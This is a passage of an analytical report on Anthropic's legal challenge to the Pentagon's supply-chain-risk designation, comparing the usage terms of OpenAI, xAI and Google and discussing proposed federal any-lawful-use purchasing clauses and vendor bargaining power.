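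On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words point to a narrower purpose. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

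The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The designation under section 4713 has stayed in force throughout because the same three judges declined to suspend it in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

### Operational certainty against freedom of contract

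The government's case rests on who is accountable for a war. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and supported the Pentagon in the appeal, but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. The appeals court made a similar point about democracy, writing that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

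The government's lawyers also told Lin that modern AI models are too enormous and opaque to evaluate like hardware, as the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) reports. At the appeal hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument helps the Pentagon less than it seems to, because it applies equally to every company that might replace Anthropic, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. If nobody can predict what a model will do, that is also a good reason not to let it fire a weapon by itself.

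Anthropic argues that a seller may set its terms and that a buyer who rejects them may go elsewhere. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them. Anthropic added that it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave, not on second-guessing military operations.

Contractors had already built Claude into products they sold to the military, so the Pentagon couldn't remove the model from its systems just by ending its own contract with Anthropic. An ordinary customer might not have this problem. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and that the Pentagon had never explained why those rules weren't enough. The need for certainty is a convincing reason to change suppliers and remove Claude from military systems, but a much weaker reason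 to forbid a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's February announcement would have done.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. Days later, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

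The weapons clause gives the customer most of the control over the limit. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon can also rewrite that policy itself, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change Anthropic's ban.

OpenAI said it had compensated with technical and practical safeguards. It would supply its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software, and involve staff with security clearances. Some of the protection therefore moved from the contract to the way OpenAI runs the system.

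In an internal memo quoted in Lin's order, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was hardly impartial, since OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost, but filters do have an obvious weakness. A filter can't distinguish a request to identify vehicles in a photograph for an analyst from the same request for a weapon. Supplying models only through the cloud is a more useful limit because it keeps them off drones that have to work without a connection, but the military could still use a cloud model to direct connected drones.

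OpenAI's approach is also hard to reconcile with the appeals court's reasoning. A company that runs the model on its own cloud and controls the filters has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over a model it could not access. If the majority's definition doesn't depend on motive, it could cover OpenAI's safeguards too. But OpenAI had accepted the any-lawful-use term, so the Pentagon had less reason to expect a refusal.

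xAI had reportedly agreed to any lawful use on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. In April, Google reportedly signed a classified agreement allowing any lawful government purpose. According to reports, it states that the system isn't intended, and shouldn't be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If the reports are accurate, the wording resembles the design statements in 1990s software licences and lets the customer decide how to use the system.

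### Federal purchasing rules

Hegseth's January order applies only to the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, proposed a similar clause for civilian purchases. Under the draft, companies would license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse work because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

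A clause like this would affect much more than weapons and surveillance. Suppose the hospital in the triage example belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. An any-lawful-use clause would probably override Anthropic's requirement that a person review the model's triage decisions, unless some law also required the review. The hospital could then let the model rank patients without a nurse's review, and nobody would have to test whether the model was good enough to do so. The clause would remove restrictions based on the model's limits as well as those based on Anthropic's moral views.

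An agency could avoid this by writing its own conditions. It could accept the vendor's warning as evidence, test the model with its own staff, and require a nurse's review under hospital policy. The any-lawful-use term allows these steps but doesn't require them.

### Bargaining power

Few vendors would refuse as Anthropic did, because the government's response can cost far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the agreement's average annual value. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but even if it were several times too high, the loss would still be much larger than the agreement's annual value. A vendor with one product and a few government customers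 might go out of business before it got a ruling.

A vendor also has power when the customer badly wants its product. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. Microsoft could cut off some services to an Israeli defence ministry unit because its standard terms allowed it, whereas Google and Amazon had reportedly given up that right under Project Nimbus.

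Customers and vendors can also disagree about whether a restriction reflects a safety limit or is a defect in the product. Anthropic presented its ban on autonomous weapons as information about what Claude couldn't yet do safely. In his memo, Michael treated both bans as a fault in the product because they might make it unavailable when a commander needed it. A hospital manager could likewise call it a fault if a triage model stopped at three in the morning because no qualified nurse was free to review its answers. The stoppage would be inconvenient, but the manager would still have no evidence that the model could triage patients safely without the nurse.

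The ruling may also affect how contractors use Claude in non-military work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation that the appeals court upheld doesn't require this, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of it has reached a military system.
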